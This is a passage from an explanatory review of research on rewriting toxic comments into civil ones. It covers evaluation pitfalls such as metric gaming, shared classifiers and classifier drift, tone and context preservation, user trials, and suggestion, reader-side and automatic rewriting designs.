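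A researcher can ask an LLM judge whether the rewrite makes the same claims and criticises the same things, apart from the abuse. This is more precise than asking whether the two texts mean the same. AMEND's meaning critic works in roughly this way, checking names, facts, negation and the writer's intention. But when Wang evaluated the finished system, the content score measured only word overlap with a single reference. By that measure, "Your plan will help renters" would score 0.73 against the reference about the bad plan, while "Tenants will suffer under your weak proposal" would score only 0.31.

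More references would reduce this problem. If three people rewrite each comment and a metric compares the model's rewrite with the closest of their versions, a good rewrite is more likely to match one. But no set of references can include every good rewrite, and a rewrite that reverses the comment's opinion can still closely resemble a reference.

None of these scores accounts for the conversation either, so "Please stay away" could score well as a rewrite of "Keep the hell out" even when the original comment answers a question about a film title.

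### Training and grading with the same classifier

A developer can use a toxicity classifier to choose training pairs, reward rewrites, select the best of several candidates and grade the final system. If the same classifier does all of this, toxic rewrites that it wrongly scores as non-toxic can be counted as successes.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would get credit for repeating them.

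Selecting among candidates makes the effect stronger. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 10% of toxic rewrites. A system writes ten versions of a comment, all still toxic, and keeps the one with the best score from the classifier. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Suppose a detoxification system writes ten versions of a sentence and picks one that a classifier labels non-toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of toxic text. If all ten versions are still toxic and the classifier's errors are independent, it will pass at least one of them 65% of the time. Scoring the system with the same classifier would count those cases as successes. A second classifier with the same error rate but unrelated errors would pass the chosen version only 10% of the time. In practice, the ten versions would probably share some wording, so the errors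 on them would not be independent. Two classifiers trained on the same data may also miss the same insults, so a second classifier is only a partial safeguard.

The organisers of the 2025 contest published their toxicity classifier, which lets others check the results but also lets teams choose rewrites that score well on it. Dang and D'Elia say they chose among GemDetox's candidate rewrites by their joint score. GemDetox barely beat MetaDetox on the automatic leaderboard for the nine older languages, but MetaDetox led by 0.014 when an LLM judged the rewrites. Dang and D'Elia say GemDetox fell to third place, but they count the human rewrites as first, so it was second among the systems. The reversal is weak evidence that choosing rewrites by score inflated GemDetox's automatic result, because the gap is small and MetaDetox also used toxicity and similarity scores to choose its rewrites.

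### When the classifier changes

Even an independent classifier can make a comparison unfair if it changes between two measurements. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, selected its prompts using Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) scored the same texts again in February 2023.

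They report that the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime, and often updated it without a clear announcement.

The general fall in scores matters mainly because it did not affect every system equally. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

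Researchers run the same risk when they copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, had a published toxicity score of 33.2% (the average score of the most toxic of 25 outputs per prompt). Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs only a few months later and got 23.6%. Most of the older methods in the comparison hardly changed relative to each other. But compared with them, UDDIA looked more toxic than it had in the published results, and an older method called DAPT looked less toxic.

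Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend scoring all outputs again for every comparison. This will be impossible with Perspective once it closes, and the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have saved don't cover future rewrites. Comparing a new system with MaRCo, for example, will require MaRCo's original outputs so that another classifier can score both systems' rewrites.

TextDetox scores from 2024 and 2025 aren't comparable either, because the organisers changed both the classifier and the formula.

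### A procedure for evaluating rewrites

These problems suggest the following procedure for a developer or researcher who wants to compare several systems:

1. **Choose the test comments before building anything.** The sample should come from the site where the system will run, with the parent comments included. It should keep the comments that people consider impossible to rewrite, because a real system will meet them too.
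2. **Score two trivial systems first.** One returns every comment unchanged, and the other deletes the words on a list. If either gets a respectable joint score, the formula needs fixing before it is useful for comparing real systems.
3. **Use a different classifier for grading.** It should be an open model with a fixed version, and it should have played no part in training the systems or choosing their rewrites. If a request to a classifier fails, the researcher should repeat it. Park's program instead assigned a toxicity score of 0.5 to any text for which Perspective returned an error, which can distort a comparison.
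4. **Report the parts as well as the joint score.** A table should give civility, meaning and fluency separately, and the share of rewrites that reach a minimum on all three. The developer should set the minimums and any weights before seeing the results.
5. **Have people rate a random sample.** At least three raters, who don't know which system wrote what, should answer three questions about each rewrite. Is it rude, when read in its conversation? Does it make the same claims and criticisms as the original, apart from the abuse? Is it as easy to read as the original?
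6. **Make the sample large enough.** If 76% of 200 rewrites succeed, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 100 rewrites it is about 8 points, so small differences between systems mean little. Giving every system the same comments makes the comparison more precise.
7. **Test an LLM judge on those ratings before relying on it.** The developer should check each quality, language and type of comment separately, and compare the judge with a rule that always gives the most common answer. When the judge chooses between two rewrites, it should see them in both orders. Park counted a choice that changed with the order as a tie.
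8. **Count the two kinds of failure separately.** Park recommends reporting how often a rewrite leaves harm in place and how often it changes too much. Two systems with the same joint score can differ greatly here, and a children's forum and a political forum would not choose the same one.
9. **Publish the rewrites.** Together with the scores, prompts, model versions and dates, they allow later researchers to grade old and new systems with the same tools.

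For a small site, the human ratings are the most important step. Three raters judging 200 rewrites make 600 judgements per system, and the developer will also learn from reading the failures what kind of comment the system gets wrong.

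## Checking what a rewrite loses and whether people want it

A rewrite can repeat every claim in a comment and still lose something the writer cared about, such as anger, a joke or a way of speaking. Suppose a customer writes to a delivery company: "Y'all lost my parcel twice, you idiots. Find it today, or should I come and teach you to read an address?" Here are three possible rewrites:

- **Polite:** "Thank you for your hard work. I would be grateful for any news of my parcel."
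- **Plain:** "You have lost my parcel twice. Please find it today."
- **Angry:** "Y'all lost my parcel twice and I'm furious. Find it today, or should I come and read you the address?"

| Part of the message | Polite | Plain | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: the company lost the parcel twice | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Stance: the company is to blame | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Request: find it today | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
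| Anger | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Humour: the joke about the address | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Group voice: "y'all" | Lost | Lost | Kept |

The polite version would mislead the company because it omits that the parcel had gone missing twice. The plain version is enough to get the parcel found, but it no longer sounds like this customer. The angry version keeps the most of the original, though some readers will still find its last question rude. A rewriting system that relies on a classifier biased against a dialect may also remove inoffensive words like "y'all".

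### Removing the abuse but keeping the anger

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of a similar complaint about a slow delivery. A keyword filter blocks the message, and an overly polite rewrite leads the company's agent to misread it. The agent deals with the problem only when the rewrite keeps the anger. The paper's dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, contains 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, each with a civil rewrite in the same emotional tone and a list of the toxic words.

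The researchers first removed hate speech and attacks on groups, which they consider unsuitable for rewriting. This and other filters left 5,132 texts. The LLM Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each, with instructions to change only the toxic parts and keep the tone. Three native speakers accepted 482 drafts and corrected 1,085. They set aside 709 of the texts as non-toxic and discarded 2,856, more than half of the 5,132, as too toxic. A final check removed another 11.

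The researchers then had 17 LLMs rewrite the texts and used a classifier to label the results toxic, neutral or polite. A neutral rewrite keeps the emotion without the abuse. The table gives the percentages for three models in the order still toxic / tone kept / too polite. In the homophone texts, the writer has replaced an insult with characters that sound like it.

| Type of text | Texts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 8B |
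|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 819 | 6 / 79 / 15 | 9 / 65 / 25 | 35 / 53 / 12 |
| Insults using emojis | 49 | 41 / 51 / 8 | 33 / 59 / 8 | 67 / 27 / 6 |
| Insults using homophones | 39 | 41 / 41 / 18 | 38 / 54 / 8 | 46 / 38 / 15 |
| Single-turn dialogues | 615 | 29 / 56 / 15 | 34 / 48 / 18 | 30 / 34 / 35 |
| Longer dialogues | 34 | 59 / 38 / 3 | 29 / 56 / 15 | 53 / 9 / 38 |
| All | 1,556 | 18 / 67 / 15 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 35 / 43 / 22 |

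In Wang and colleagues' results, 16 of the 17 models left texts toxic more often than they made them too polite, although the paper says that LLMs often default to overly polite rewrites. Between 5% and 22% of each model's rewrites were overly polite. GPT-o1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest shares but left 38% and 36% of the texts toxic, so a model that rarely makes texts too polite can still fail to detoxify many of them.

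These percentages are rough. Three of the five types have fewer than 50 texts, so a single text can shift a result by 2 or 3 points. The classifier's training set also had exactly four times as many examples as the dataset has texts, in a ratio of one toxic to two neutral to one polite. That suggests the classifier was trained on every test sentence and its human rewrite, so it may have scored rewrites higher for resembling the human one, whatever their tone. All the models are also old by late 2026.

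In a separate test, annotators compared a tone-keeping rewrite with a polite one for 100 texts and chose the tone-keeping version 79 times when asked which better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity. That question put rewrites that dropped the anger at a disadvantage, and recipients might have chosen differently.

### How a rewrite changes the impression of its writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured what readers infer about people who write with AI. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

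The AI versions made writers seem 3.7 points less angry and 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale, and made their political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme. They also made writers seem richer and better educated, and about quadrupled the odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker. A rewrite can therefore hide a person's background even when it keeps the same argument.

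The effects were smaller when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite, as a detoxification system would. The average change across 20 scales was then 4.8 points, compared with 10.5 when it had only the writer's level of agreement with a statement. But these were political paragraphs of at least 100 words, not abusive comments, so the study doesn't show how much anger an insult would lose when detoxified.

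Similarly, *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that people's own emails varied widely in tone, but that LLM rewrites moved them towards the same formal, empathetic style.

### Rewriting a reply in its conversation

The tone and purpose of a reply often depend on the comment it answers. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had two older LLMs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-NeoX, rewrite replies with and without the parent comment in the prompt. For each of 90 highly toxic replies, three crowd workers then read the parent comment and compared the two rewrites.

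The workers found the context-aware rewrite more natural and fitting in about 50% of cases and the other rewrite in about 20%, and they rated the rest as ties. They also thought the context-aware rewrite better preserved the writer's intended meaning. The researchers used a 10% significance level, which is looser than the usual 5%, but the gap is large.

The examples show a weakness in the context-aware rewrites. In one, a user asks what others would do in a zombie apocalypse, and someone replies, with a swear word, that they would kill themselves. When the model wasn't shown the question, it wrote "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die", which turns a dark joke into a cry for help. Given the question, it wrote "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse." Yerukola and colleagues consider this closer to what the writer meant. It no longer sounds like a cry for help, but it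 also drops the joke and doesn't answer the question.

In another example, a user complains of a sore throat and someone replies with a crude joke about oral sex. The context-aware rewrite of the joke was "I hope you feel better soon," which fits the conversation well but expresses a wish that the writer didn't. A rewrite can therefore fit the conversation better than another while keeping less of the original message.

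Yerukola and colleagues also proposed a score called CtxSimFit, which combines similarity to the original with fit to the conversation:

CtxSimFit = α × similarity to the original + (1 − α) × probability that the rewrite follows the parent

The similarity is BERTScore. The probability comes from BERT, whose original training included judging whether one sentence follows another. With α at 0.5, both parts count equally. These are GPT-3.5's average scores across detoxification and two other rewriting tasks:

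| Context given to the model | Similarity | Follows the parent | CtxSimFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real parent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| None | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Random text | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Rewrites made without context score higher on similarity alone, but those made with the real parent comment rank higher once the score also counts how well a rewrite follows that comment.

For detoxification, CtxSimFit had a correlation of 0.82 with the workers' judgements of how well a rewrite fitted its context. Ordinary similarity scores did far worse, averaging at most 0.23 across the three tasks. But CtxSimFit's result depends heavily on α. The correlation fell from 0.82 at α = 0.5 to 0.67 at 0.4 and 0.53 at 0.6, so 0.5 may not be the best setting for other data. CtxSimFit also has an advantage in predicting these judgements because half of its score measures fit directly. It could still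 give a high score to "I hope you feel better soon".

CtxSimFit has no term for toxicity, so an unchanged reply can score very well. This is appropriate when the reply is "Keep the hell out" as the title of a film, but not when it is a real insult. A developer would need to combine CtxSimFit with a toxicity score that also takes the parent comment into account.

Later work has moved from single replies to whole conversations. ToxiRewriteCN includes dialogues of up to 13 turns, and 20 of the 34 longer ones were still toxic after GPT-4o rewrote them. Hostility can build up over several turns, so a model that edits individual words can miss it. But Wang and colleagues did not test the same replies with and without the surrounding conversation, so their results don't show how much the context helped.

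### Texts with no civil version

Some comments contain nothing but hostility, while others make a claim that is itself hostile. A rewrite could turn "Immigrants are vermin and should be thrown out" into "I believe immigrants harm society and should leave," which is more polite but still condemns a whole group.

Researchers usually leave both kinds out of their training data, but Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *DetoxLLM*, kept them. They call a text non-detoxifiable if nobody can make it non-toxic without changing its meaning. Their system handles such a text in three steps:

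1. It explains why the text is toxic.
2. It writes a non-toxic version, even if this changes the meaning.
3. A second model compares the two versions and warns the user if they don't mean the same.

The second model is a version of BERT trained on ChatGPT's judgements of whether pairs of texts matched in meaning. The researchers tested it on two kinds of pairs. It should give no warning for toxic sentences from ParaDetox paired with their human rewrites. It should give a warning for sentences that ParaDetox's workers had failed to rewrite, paired with rewrites from the researchers' own system. The model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best existing paraphrase detector.

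Suppose 40 in 100 sentences have no good rewrite, as in ParaDetox, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs. It would flag 33 of those 40, miss the other seven and wrongly flag about 10 of the remaining 60.

The detector might do worse in real use, because people wrote the good rewrites in the test and a model wrote the bad ones. People had mostly changed a word or two, while the model tended to change more, so the detector could have scored well based only on how much of each sentence had changed. A fairer test would use the model's rewrites for both the good and the bad examples.

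A warning also leaves the decision to the user, who can still post the polite version. For a comment that only wishes someone harm, a site could decline to offer a rewrite.

### Does politeness make a hateful claim more acceptable?

Rewriting a hostile claim in polite words could do more harm than leaving it alone. Readers and moderators often recognise hate by its language, so they may miss a polite version, which may also persuade more people.

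*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network with LLMs as its users. Users who disagreed with a post in favour of remote work moved towards its author's opinion by an average of 0.23, but by only 0.06 when the post also said that anyone who disagreed "just isn't paying attention". This is weak evidence about real prejudice, because the users weren't people and few people find remote work a hateful topic.

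In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing was more persuasive the more it distorted the writer's image. But a trial of polite rephrasing in chats about gun policy, described below, found no extra effect on participants' views.

The best reply to the objection is that a site should judge the original comment before rewriting it. If the claim breaks the site's rules, the site should reject it rather than publish a polite version. If the rules allow the claim, its targets would usually have to read the same claim with insults if the site didn't rewrite it.

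This reply holds only if the site can recognise hateful claims, but classifiers often miss hate that contains no slurs. Some politely reworded hate would therefore get through. The risk is highest when a system rewrites comments automatically, because it could produce many polite versions of hateful claims without anyone checking them.

### Trials with people

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested rephrasing in online chats about gun regulation. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans with people who disagreed with them. In some chats, one partner got suggestions from GPT-3 before sending a message. On every other turn, whatever the message's tone, GPT-3 offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged the other person's view as legitimate, and one was more polite. The user could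 send any of these, edit a message or keep the original.

Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. (The paper counts 1,798 accepted suggestions but 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so the totals may count each suggestion twice. The rate would be the same.)

The assistant mainly benefited the user's chat partner. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' views. The gain in respect was about 6 points in chats that lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in chats that long. The assistant's users also became more respectful of their opponents, but didn't rate their conversations higher.

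Views on gun policy changed no more than in ordinary chats. The researchers contacted the participants again almost three months later and found no lasting effects.

Argyle and colleagues also checked that the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals. This is a weak test of meaning, since "guns should be banned" and "guns should not be banned" have the same topic. Someone insulting a stranger might also accept far fewer suggestions than the participants did, because they had agreed to join a study and the assistant rephrased their ordinary messages as well as rude ones.

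A larger trial on Twitter did target offensive messages but didn't suggest rewrites. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) enrolled 219,052 users who were about to send an offensive reply. Half saw a prompt that showed their reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. In an earlier check, raters who could see the parent tweet judged 95% of the replies selected for prompting to be toxic.

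Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged them from taking part in conversations. They also received fewer offensive replies to the tweets that had triggered a prompt.

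Offensive replies fell by less than 31%, the share of prompted replies that users revised or cancelled. One reason is that many offensive replies never triggered a prompt, partly because users could get at most two prompts a day. On average, each user in the prompted group wrote about 1.9 replies that triggered a prompt, and revised or cancelled about 0.6 of them. But each sent only 0.4 fewer offensive replies than users in the control group, so some of the revised replies were probably still offensive.

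The effect also faded, as users became more likely to send a reply unchanged with each prompt they saw. The most frequent offenders were about as likely as other users to revise or cancel the first time, so the effect didn't fade just because they saw more prompts.

Neither trial tested the central idea of detoxification, which is to offer someone a civil version of a toxic comment. A fair test would randomly assign people about to post a toxic comment to see nothing, a request to reconsider or a suggested rewrite. It would also ask those who accepted a rewrite whether it kept their meaning.

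*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports an experiment with seven Reddit communities and 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments. The researchers invited some of them to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour, but found no significant change over the following month. A conversation after someone posts is different from a suggestion before they post, but the result makes a lasting change in habits seem less likely.

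The other study, *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), looks at people who respond to hate. Participants wrote counterspeech either alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. They considered their messages more effective with AI, but less authentic. Only those who co-wrote with the AI without guidance felt their messages reflected their real thoughts significantly less.

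### Suggestions to the author

A site can suggest a rewrite to the author, let readers choose to see one, or replace the comment automatically. A suggestion interferes least with free expression, because the author can refuse it. *DeMod* (2024) presents a ChatGPT-based tool that detects toxicity in a draft, explains it and suggests a change.

People who want to hurt someone will ignore the suggestion. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), an overview of design ideas, lists several other drawbacks: frequent suggestions annoy people, the software may misread the tone, and its standard of civility may reflect one culture. The tool also has to process drafts that the user may never post. The overview proposes letting users switch the feature off and running the model on their own device, so that drafts stay private.

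Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the writer has checked it. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Yet the AI made their opinions seem more extreme, which most of them said they didn't want. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

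A suggestion tool should therefore make changes in meaning easy to see. Besides showing both the original and the rewrite, it could mark any deleted claim and offer an angry but civil version as well as a polite one. None of these studies tested whether such a display works better than a general warning.

### An option for the reader

A reader who doesn't want to see abuse could have software rewrite it on their own screen, leaving the original post unchanged for everyone else. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) presents a browser extension called DIY-MOD that works this way. Users describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid, and the extension blurs, redraws or rewrites the matching parts of a post and marks everything it has changed.

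Rashed and Jahanbakhsh designed their system for personal sensitivities that no general rule could cover. One of the 12 people they interviewed found pregnancy announcements painful after a miscarriage. Another was recovering from binge eating and wanted to see his friends without the food in their photos. In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh argue that hiding the whole post, or blocking the person who wrote it, would make such users lose contact with people they care about.

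The same approach could work for insults. Protasov and colleagues suggest a related use, in which a video service would rewrite abusive language for children. A parent would probably make the choice in that case.

A rewrite that only the reader sees can still cause trouble in a conversation. If the software softens "you're an idiot" to "I disagree", the reader may send a friendly reply that puzzles everyone else. Softening a threat is worse, because the target may need to know about it. The tool should let the reader open the original with one click, and it should never soften a threat without marking the change.

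### Automatic replacement

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced automatic rewriting of chat on a gaming platform with millions of daily users, many of them teenagers. Roblox used to replace forbidden language with hash signs. Now its software rephrases profanity in real time, so "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" The feature works only in chat between age-checked users in similar age groups and people they have approved as trusted contacts.

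The case for automatic rewriting is strongest in fast games. If a player types a warning about a monster and includes a swear word, a teammate needs to read it at once. The player has no time to consider a suggested rewording, and replacing the message with hash signs would hide the warning. A rewrite lets more of the message through than blocking does.

Roblox also tells everyone in the chat that it has rephrased a message, and still counts the original as a violation. Without that count, automatic rewriting could make a persistent offender look civil to the moderators. The company concedes that it won't always rephrase things perfectly, but its announcement gives no error rate. It reports a 5% fall in filtered messages from an earlier experiment that tested warnings and time-outs, not rephrasing.

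In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody accepts that parents may welcome the feature but calls it a dangerous proof of concept. A government could require similar software to change the content of political comments as well as their style. The software could also show the changed version only to other people, so the author would never find out. Roblox's notices prevent this, but another company could leave them out.

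Automatic replacement is hardest to justify where people argue about politics or criticise those in power. Removing the swearing from "Hurry tf up!" barely changes the meaning. But if a system turned "This minister is a bloody disgrace" into "This minister has faced some challenges", it would attribute to the author an opinion they don't hold. Blocking the comment would also restrict the author's speech, but it wouldn't misrepresent their opinion.
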